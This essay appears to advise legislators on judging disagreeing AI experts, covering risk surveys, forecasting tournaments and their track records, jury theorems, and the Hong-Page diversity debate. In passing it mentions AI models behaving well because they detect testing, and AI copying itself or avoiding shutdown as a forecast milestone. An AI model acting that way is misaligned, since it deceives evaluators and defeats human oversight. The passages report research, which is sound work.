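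She can also ask the experts to state their disagreement in a form that can be checked. If one expert tells an official that a new model is safe and another says it is dangerous, the official could ask each of them, before an independent test, what result they expect and what result would change their mind. It is useful to learn that an expert would accept no result as evidence against her view. If the experts expect different results, outsiders will have a small track record to judge them by after the test. This works best for questions about what a model can do today.

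The legislator can often decide how to vote without settling which expert is right. She can suspend judgement on their disagreement but still has to vote, because rejecting a bill is also a decision. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 20% and another at 1%, the disaster would cost 200 units, and a safety rule would prevent it. The rule would save 40 units on average by the first estimate and 2 by the second. If it costs 1 unit, both estimates support it. If it costs 10, only the first does, and she has to decide which expert to trust. She can use this method to work out which disputes deserve her time. A requirement to report serious incidents, for example, may cost little enough to be justified on either expert's estimate.

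### When experts disagree about values

To do the calculation, the legislator must know how bad a disaster would be compared with the cost of preventing it. Experts can help her estimate deaths or lost income, but weighing deaths against income is a question of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. Two advisers might agree that a model has a one in a hundred chance of helping someone carry out an attack, and still disagree about whether to release it.

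Track records can't settle a dispute of that kind, because no later event can show that a one in a hundred risk was acceptable. If the attack never happens, the adviser who opposed the release may still have been right to think the gamble unfair to the people who might have died. Agreement among AI researchers carries no extra weight either, since they may share values that the public doesn't. The legislator can still check whether each adviser is consistent, for instance by asking him whether he would accept the same risk from a nuclear power station.

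Values also affect what experts present as fact. The philosopher Hugh Lacey (2018) argues in *How Trustworthy and Authoritative Is Scientific Input into Public Policy Deliberations?* that values influence which risks scientists investigate and how much evidence they require before a claim about risk can guide policy. An expert who calls a model "safe" means that its risks fall below a limit that somebody has chosen. Anderson likewise says that ordinary people may criticise a scientific theory for leaving out values that matter. A legislator can ask experts to state their estimate of the risk, their uncertainty and their recommendation separately, so that she can accept the estimate and reject the recommendation.

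Interests also matter differently in questions of value than in questions of fact. If a nurse who may lose her job to an AI system says it makes too many mistakes, a legislator should look for confirmation from someone with less to lose. But if the question is how many jobs to give up for cheaper care, the nurse's stake is a reason to listen to her.

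## How far AI experts disagree, and how their forecasts turned out

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is. In a recent survey by the research group AI Impacts, 26% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 25% or more, while 49% put it below 10%. A legislator who consulted two respondents at random would have about a one in four chance (2 × 0.26 × 0.49) of getting one from each group.

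### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024, more than a year and a half before the Hugging Face breach, and published the survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

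An expert in this survey is therefore anyone who recently published a paper on AI, whether or not they have studied its risks. The sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. It may also have too few senior researchers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invited researchers in general. AI Impacts defends its methods by noting that a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the 10% who replied hold the same views as everyone else who was invited.

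In the main risk question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Both figures include losses of power that people might survive, so neither is an estimate of extinction alone.

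Respondents disagreed just as much about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety. They also worried more about other harms than about AI escaping control. AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In O'Donovan's survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio is right that these views are compatible, because someone can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still worry more day to day about something else.

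Interviews with company insiders partly fill the gap in the sample. The non-profit Palisade Research has published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Some insiders are clearly very worried, but the interviews can't establish how many, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative and include too many members of safety teams.

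### How much depends on the question

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest one. But when the latest survey asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it.

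The method of analysis also affects the forecasts. Each respondent gives three year-probability pairs. An analyst fits a curve to each respondent's pairs, then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement, so two analysts could get different headline years from the same answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, uses a standing panel instead. Its experts include computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The Institute also consults a large sample of the American public and about 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events. An expert on this panel may be an economist who has never trained a model, which makes sense if the question is about AI's effects on society.

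Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but expected it in 2047.

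The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of 2042 for a machine that could do every task, which sounds harder to achieve. The two groups' medians are some fifteen years apart, and nobody can say how much of that gap comes from differences between the experts and how much from the wording of the questions.

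The panel's forecasts also vary widely around the median. In 2025 the Institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Across all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

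Some survey questions have panelists predict how the panel will vote, and readers can mistake the answers for forecasts of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the Institute for presenting one such answer as the probability of an event. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still answer 20% for rapid progress because she expects a fifth of her colleagues to choose it. The Institute has since corrected the error.

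An online poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 defined AGI more loosely, as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of the 103 researchers who took part said AGI already existed, while 4% said nobody could ever build it. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages, but some of these researchers may disagree more about what "AGI" means than about what AI systems can do.

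### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Many people who work on AI safety suspect that their critics haven't read the relevant research. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies.

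Field asked participants how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which he had based on objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Each participant then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, and the fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse that did not mention existential risk.

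The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people could control, tended to think others overstated the risk of catastrophe, and wanted AGI sooner. Others expected future AI to act as an agent with drives of its own, and were more cautious. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the two clusters are less separate than they appear in public arguments.

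Many participants did not know basic terms in AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term means that agents with different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% knew no more than the name of "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

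Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But the causation could be reversed, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23²). And people can grasp an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

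Field's experiment with the readings also gives little support to the idea that ignorance explains the dispute. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is a weak test of what a course of study might do, and only 87 people continued past it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that funded his survey, and the averages he reports for them are consistent with a group of only seven people. They knew slightly less about machine learning than other participants did, so either side could attribute the dispute to the other's lack of knowledge.

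Experts who know the same facts can also draw different conclusions from them. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes such a dispute over tests of how well AI can do AI research. Some people think automating this research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. Better tests would help settle what current systems can do, but much of that disagreement would remain.

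### Whether argument narrows the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether experts could persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes it as bringing together superforecasters and experts on existential risks. The 169 participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and could win money for persuasive explanations. Few changed their minds much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

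Superforecasters may not have known enough about AI, and the experts may have had too little time to explain it. The Institute therefore arranged a longer debate in 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how eleven experts worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, read about and debated the issues over eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

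Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two sides by only one point.

The worried group and the sceptics were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their dispute was about how soon AI could become so dangerous. The sceptics expected slower change and wanted stronger evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The 22 participants were selected because they disagreed,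 so they can't represent the whole field, but their case shows that people can still disagree after a long and well-organised discussion.

### How the forecasts turned out

If argument doesn't settle the matter, a legislator might turn to track records, which Goldman considered perhaps the best evidence available to a novice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the eventual results on four tests.

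| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but it is hard to say by how much. If each group were a single forecaster and the four results were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the ratio between the products of the two columns. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that trend would have been wrong on every test. If the four results count as only one piece of evidence, the advantage is closer to 3 to 1.

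Experts' higher forecasts for AI may also reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress. Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, and experts in that field overestimated it more than superforecasters did. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were more accurate than educated members of the public, but not more accurate than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

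More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AI's best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, and the median expert's forecast was 14%. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that actual results have outpaced most of the forecasts.

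The spring 2026 panel also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made most of the progress that the median expert expected for the year, with more than seven months left.

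Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they expected scores near 90% by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 80%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were to blame. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit that found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem honestly may therefore have been unable to score much above 84%, and the forecasters' error may have had more to do with the test than with the models.

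Forecasts of AGI have a longer but less useful record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a finding that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, though this comes from a small set of predictions. The date from the latest AI Impacts survey was 18 years away, which fits that pattern, but the 2016 date was 45 years away, so researchers have not simply been repeating the same interval.

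### What the records can't settle

The Institute's most important result for legislators is that participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly. The correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Legislators therefore can't use the tournament's scores to decide whether the worried experts or the sceptics are right.

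This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends, so luck affected each person's score and would hide a modest relationship. The forecasters were also unusual in that they volunteered for months of unfamiliar work, and the superforecasters had earned the title on questions about world events. Such people may be good at resisting exaggerated claims but slow to recognise a real break from the past.

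Forecasts about catastrophe are even harder to score. If the world reaches 2100 safely, that outcome would favour the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration by only 1.25 to 1, because they gave it a 99.88% chance and the worried group gave it 80% (0.9988 / 0.80). A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the worried group, but it would come too late to be useful. Some of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. For example, AI experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The answer will help to judge their expectations about capabilities, but not whether people could control such a system.

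### What this means for choosing a panel

A government choosing scientific advisers on AI should appoint people from both camps. Neither argument nor track records have shown which side is right, so an official who appoints only one side has largely decided the panel's conclusion in advance. A small panel can also end up one-sided by chance. If an official picked five members at random from AI Impacts' survey respondents, there would be a 22% chance (0.74⁵) that none of them put the risk of disaster at 25% or more.

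Equal numbers of seats might not be fair, because the most quotable views are also the most extreme. Field mentions one researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and says LeCun considers it effectively zero. A panel divided between people like them would leave out the many researchers in between. Surveys can show selectors roughly how far opinions range. But candidates could adjust their stated estimates to win a reserved seat, so it would be safer to use opinions they published before recruitment began.

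Once appointed, members should write down their forecasts separately before discussing them, with precise definitions of terms such as AGI. In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The panel should still publish the whole spread. The average is 10% whether all ten members put a risk at 10% or five say 1% and five say 19%, but in the second case a government has good reason to ask why the two groups disagree. The UN panel's statement of "broad consensus" did not show readers how its members' views were spread.

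When a panel publishes its members' disagreements, officials who want to delay can point to them, and those who want to act can quote only the most frightening estimates. A panel can reduce this problem by reporting its members' recommendations separately from their risk estimates. Most respondents to AI Impacts' survey wanted more safety research although their risk estimates differed enormously, and a government could fund that research without waiting for them to agree on the risk.

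## Whether more varied groups judge better

An official who appoints AI experts from both camps avoids deciding the panel's conclusion in advance, but a mixed panel isn't necessarily more accurate than a uniform one. Accuracy depends on how able the members are, how they differ and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result on the subject in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members err independently. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

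For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. If three members are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The table gives the results for larger groups and for groups that break one of Condorcet's conditions.

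| Members | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

When members are right less than half the time, a larger group is more reliably wrong. Intelligent people can be wrong this often if a question is misleading, for instance if a model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested.

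The last column assumes that all the members rely on the same evidence, which is sound three times in four. Each member is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% when it is misleading, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority can't do much better than 75%, because adding members cancels out their separate mistakes but not the one they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a theorem of this kind and calls its conclusion more realistic than Condorcet's near-certainty. It also points out that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. Members who never speak to one another may still have read the same reports and learnt the same methods.

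Adding less able members can also make a group less accurate. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time, independently, reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. Adding two members who are right 75% of the time raises this to 93%, but adding two who are right 55% of the time lowers it to 85%. The weaker pair lower the group's accuracy only because their votes count as much as the experts'. If votes were weighted optimally for each member's accuracy, two people at 55% could never outvote an expert at 80%, and adding them would not make the group less accurate. But selectors rarely know these percentages, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a stand-in such as a university degree may be misleading.

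The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model can write working malware is such a question, but philosophers disagree about whether questions of value, such as how much risk of malware to accept, have correct answers.

### The error of an average

Many questions about AI ask for a number, and a panel can answer them by averaging its members' estimates. An identity relates the error of the average to the errors of the individuals:

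(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the spread of those estimates. Suppose the true value is 50 and three people guess 10, 30 and 80. Their average is 40, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, which average 966.7. The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from 40, which is the mean of 900, 100 and 1,600, or 866.7. Subtracting it from 966.7 gives 100.

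Because the spread can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average individual's. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the identity the diversity prediction theorem. Adding people who disagree with the group doesn't always reduce its error, because a newcomer changes both the average individual error and the spread.

| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
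|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 80 | 966.7 | 866.7 | 100 |
| 10, 30, 80, 90 | 1,125 | 1,118.75 | 6.25 |
| 10, 30, 80, 160 | 3,750 | 3,350 | 400 |

Both newcomers make the group more varied. The one who guesses 90 is as far from the truth as the group's worst member, but he nearly eliminates the group's error because he errs in the opposite direction to the group. The one who guesses 160 quadruples the group's error. A selector who doesn't know the truth can't tell in advance which kind of newcomer she is adding, so she can't use the diversity prediction theorem to decide whom to appoint. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls the theorem empty, but it does explain why averaging helps.

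### Can varied problem-solvers beat the best ones?

People solving a problem together can improve on one another's partial solutions, which neither voting nor averaging allows. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this with 2,000 points on a circle, each representing a solution with a random quality value between 0 and 100. Their problem-solvers were simple search programs, each defined by three numbers. A program with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checks 1 step ahead, then 4, then 11, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps reaches one. In a group, each program starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

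Hong and Page ranked all the possible programs by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten picked at random. When steps could be up to 12 points long, the best group averaged 92.56 and the random group averaged 94.53 over 50 trials. With steps of up to 20 points, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. The best programs tended to use the same step lengths and so got stuck in the same places, while a random group usually had at least one program that could move on.

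The random programs were not much worse than the best ones. In one typical run, the best program scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation is therefore closer to choosing between excellent and very good engineers than between engineers and people with no engineering training.

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no problem-solver ever makes a solution worse and that none can always find the best solution alone. It also assumes that for every inferior solution, at least one problem-solver can move to a different one, and that one problem-solver performs better alone than any other. Under these assumptions, if the pool is large enough, a large enough random group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

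Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy on this theorem in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She reasoned that nobody knows which political problems will arise, so nobody can choose the right mix of minds in advance, and the easiest way to get a good mix is to include everyone. She called this "Numbers Trump Ability". This argument would fail if inclusive groups made worse decisions, unlike her case for citizens' assemblies, which rests on fairness.

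### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson shows an error in the theorem with a counterexample. There are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One problem-solver goes straight from the worst solution to the best but stays put on either of the middle two. Two others can leave a middle solution only for the other middle one, which is worth the same. The example meets every assumption of the theorem, yet the three together do no better than the first alone. The theorem must also assume that no two solutions have equal value.

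She also considers the corrected theorem trivial. Suppose there are six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six at least once, and together these six always find the best solution. But 10,000 rolls will almost certainly pick the best problem-solver more than fifty times, so the best fifty picks will all be copies of it. Because the copies are identical programs, they all get stuck in the same place. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every problem-solver with a group containing only copies of one. An employer never faces that choice, because two applicants who are good at the same work still don't do it identically.

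Thompson attributes the simulation's result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. When she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they always did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, gives a good answer to the claim about randomness, arguing that Thompson's result shows the need for a better measure of diversity. Hong and Page's measure counts the programs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both check the same three steps. In Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, groups built without any randomness to cover as many different step lengths as possible did significantly better than random groups because their tools were more varied.

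The replies to the charge of triviality are weaker. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) regards Thompson's mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he values her discussion of randomness. In a conference draft, *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) point out that every theorem's conclusion is already contained in its premises, and that people still find this one surprising. That is true, but the theorem still relies on clones, and Romaniega finds that ability beats diversity in a similar model without them. Landemore and Sakai also acknowledge that nobody has yet formally proved "Numbers Trump Ability".

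A more useful criticism is that the "best" problem-solvers in the simulation were lucky more than expert. Grim and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 random landscapes, their name for the set of values around the circle, and random groups of nine beat groups of the best performers 97.6% of the time. But a program that did best on one landscape was no more likely than others to do well on the next. The researchers then made neighbouring points similar in value, as they often are in real problems, where a small change to a good design usually gives another fairly good design. This let skill carry over from one landscape to the next, and once the landscapes were smooth enough, groups of the best performers won by a small margin. Random groups regained the lead when the researchers allowed a much wider range of step lengths.

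Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also reran the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. The modest point that remains is that several excellent people with the same methods can all get stuck where someone with a different method would not.

Landemore and Sakai draw a bolder conclusion from a review that began with 2,662 works citing Hong and Page's research. They would rely on experts where people can calculate the odds, and shift power towards larger groups of non-experts as uncertainty grows. Long-run AI risk is highly uncertain, so their rule would favour ordinary citizens. But uncertainty also makes it harder for laypeople to be right more than half the time. Educated members of the public did worse than both experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's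 tournament.

### Experiments with people

Simulations of group problem-solving leave out the way people can defer to one another out of politeness. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students estimated quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each, and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the other members' estimates or their average, and others saw neither.

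Seeing others' estimates made the students more confident and their estimates more alike, but did not make the groups' collective estimates more accurate. By the identity, if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the average individual's error must have fallen, so each student had a good reason to move towards the others' estimates.

Social influence can also improve a group's judgement. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, put 1,360 people into online groups of 40. The average estimate improved in groups where everyone had the same number of contacts, because people who were far from the truth revised their answers more than people who were close to it. When everyone could see one central person, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

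Small-group discussion did even better in an experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. People within a group could correct one another, and because the groups didn't confer, one group's mistake didn't spread to the others. A panel on AI governance may find this success harder to repeat, because the experiment's questions had known answers and nobody's career depended on what they said.

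Group discussion often fails when each member knows something different. In "hidden profile" experiments, researchers give all members some of the same facts and each member a few that nobody else has, so the best choice is clear only if the members pool everything. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups talked much more about the facts that everyone had, and they were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full set of facts. A panel that includes a biologist and a security engineer may therefore gain little from either unless someone asks each of them what they know that the others don't.

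Some researchers now use AI to run the discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system in experiments with 5,734 people. Members of small groups in Britain privately gave their opinions on political questions. The system drafted a group statement, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The experiments measured agreement, which is useful on questions of value, but on a question of fact it may only mean that everyone has accepted the same mistake.

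The danger would be greater if many groups used the same AI model, or similar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If panel members each ask a chatbot to summarise the evidence, they may all adopt the same error without copying one another.

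The best mix of people also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, cites earlier findings that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, but less on difficult technical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose solutions are hard to prove right. A panel might therefore ask all its members to estimate how likely an AI-enabled cyberattack is, but only a few of its strongest engineers to examine a model's safeguards.

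### Background and method

Most arguments for varied panels concern differences in members' nationality, sex or ethnicity, which Hong and Page call identity diversity. The mathematical results, however, concern differences in what members know and how they reason. Hong and Page call this functional diversity, and their model includes only this kind. They think background can influence how people approach a problem, but warn that groups with varied backgrounds often have more conflict and find it harder to communicate.

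A person's background is most likely to add new knowledge when the question concerns something that people from that background have experienced. A computer scientist who speaks Tigrinya can catch the medical mistranslation that the UN panel reported, which a colleague who speaks only English would miss. But if the question is how many errors a model's code contains, the two may know much the same things, particularly if they studied under the same professor.

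A member's background can also change how the rest of the group behaves. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) compared all-white mock juries with racially mixed ones in the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information, partly because their white members cited more facts than white jurors in all-white juries did. Those white members also made fewer errors. Race was clearly relevant to that trial, so the effect might be weaker in a discussion of computer security. The study also couldn't show that mixed juries reached more accurate verdicts, since there was no known correct verdict.

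Diversity can also mean that a group resembles a population, which is different from its members being unlike one another. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they confuse such meanings. If nine in ten of the world's AI researchers used the same methods, a perfectly representative panel of 40 would include 36 people who used them. Selectors who wanted independent judgements would have to over-represent researchers who use rare methods.

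### What this means for a panel of 40

Suppose the members of a panel each estimate a risk, with errors that are equally large on average, and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The average of *n* estimates is then as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. If ρ is 0.3, a panel of 40 is about as accurate as three independent experts, and adding members could never raise that number above 3.3. If ρ were 0.1, the same panel would be about as accurate as eight independent experts.

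The same reasoning shows which exclusions make a group less accurate. Suppose the errors of experts trained in one tradition have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and no correlation with the errors of experts from another tradition. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

| Panel | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|
| 40 from one tradition | 3.1 |
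| 30 from one tradition and 10 from another | 4.9 |
| The same panel without the 10 in the minority | 3.1 |
| The same panel without 10 of the majority | 5.3 |
| 20 from each tradition | 6.0 |

Removing the ten minority members reduces the panel's value by more than a third, while removing ten from the majority slightly improves it. A government that left out all the security engineers, all the social scientists, or everyone sceptical of catastrophe could weaken its panel in the same way as removing the minority members, even if everyone it appointed was excellent. Leaving out one nationality would reduce accuracy only a little if its experts had the same training and evidence as the others, though it might still be unfair. It would lower accuracy more if those experts were the only people who had seen how the systems fail in their country.

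The table assumes that both traditions are equally accurate. Independent errors alone don't justify adding ten astrologers to a panel of astronomers. Citizens who know little about a technical question might also make an equally weighted vote less accurate, but a panel can avoid this by hearing their evidence and leaving the estimate to members who understand the subject.

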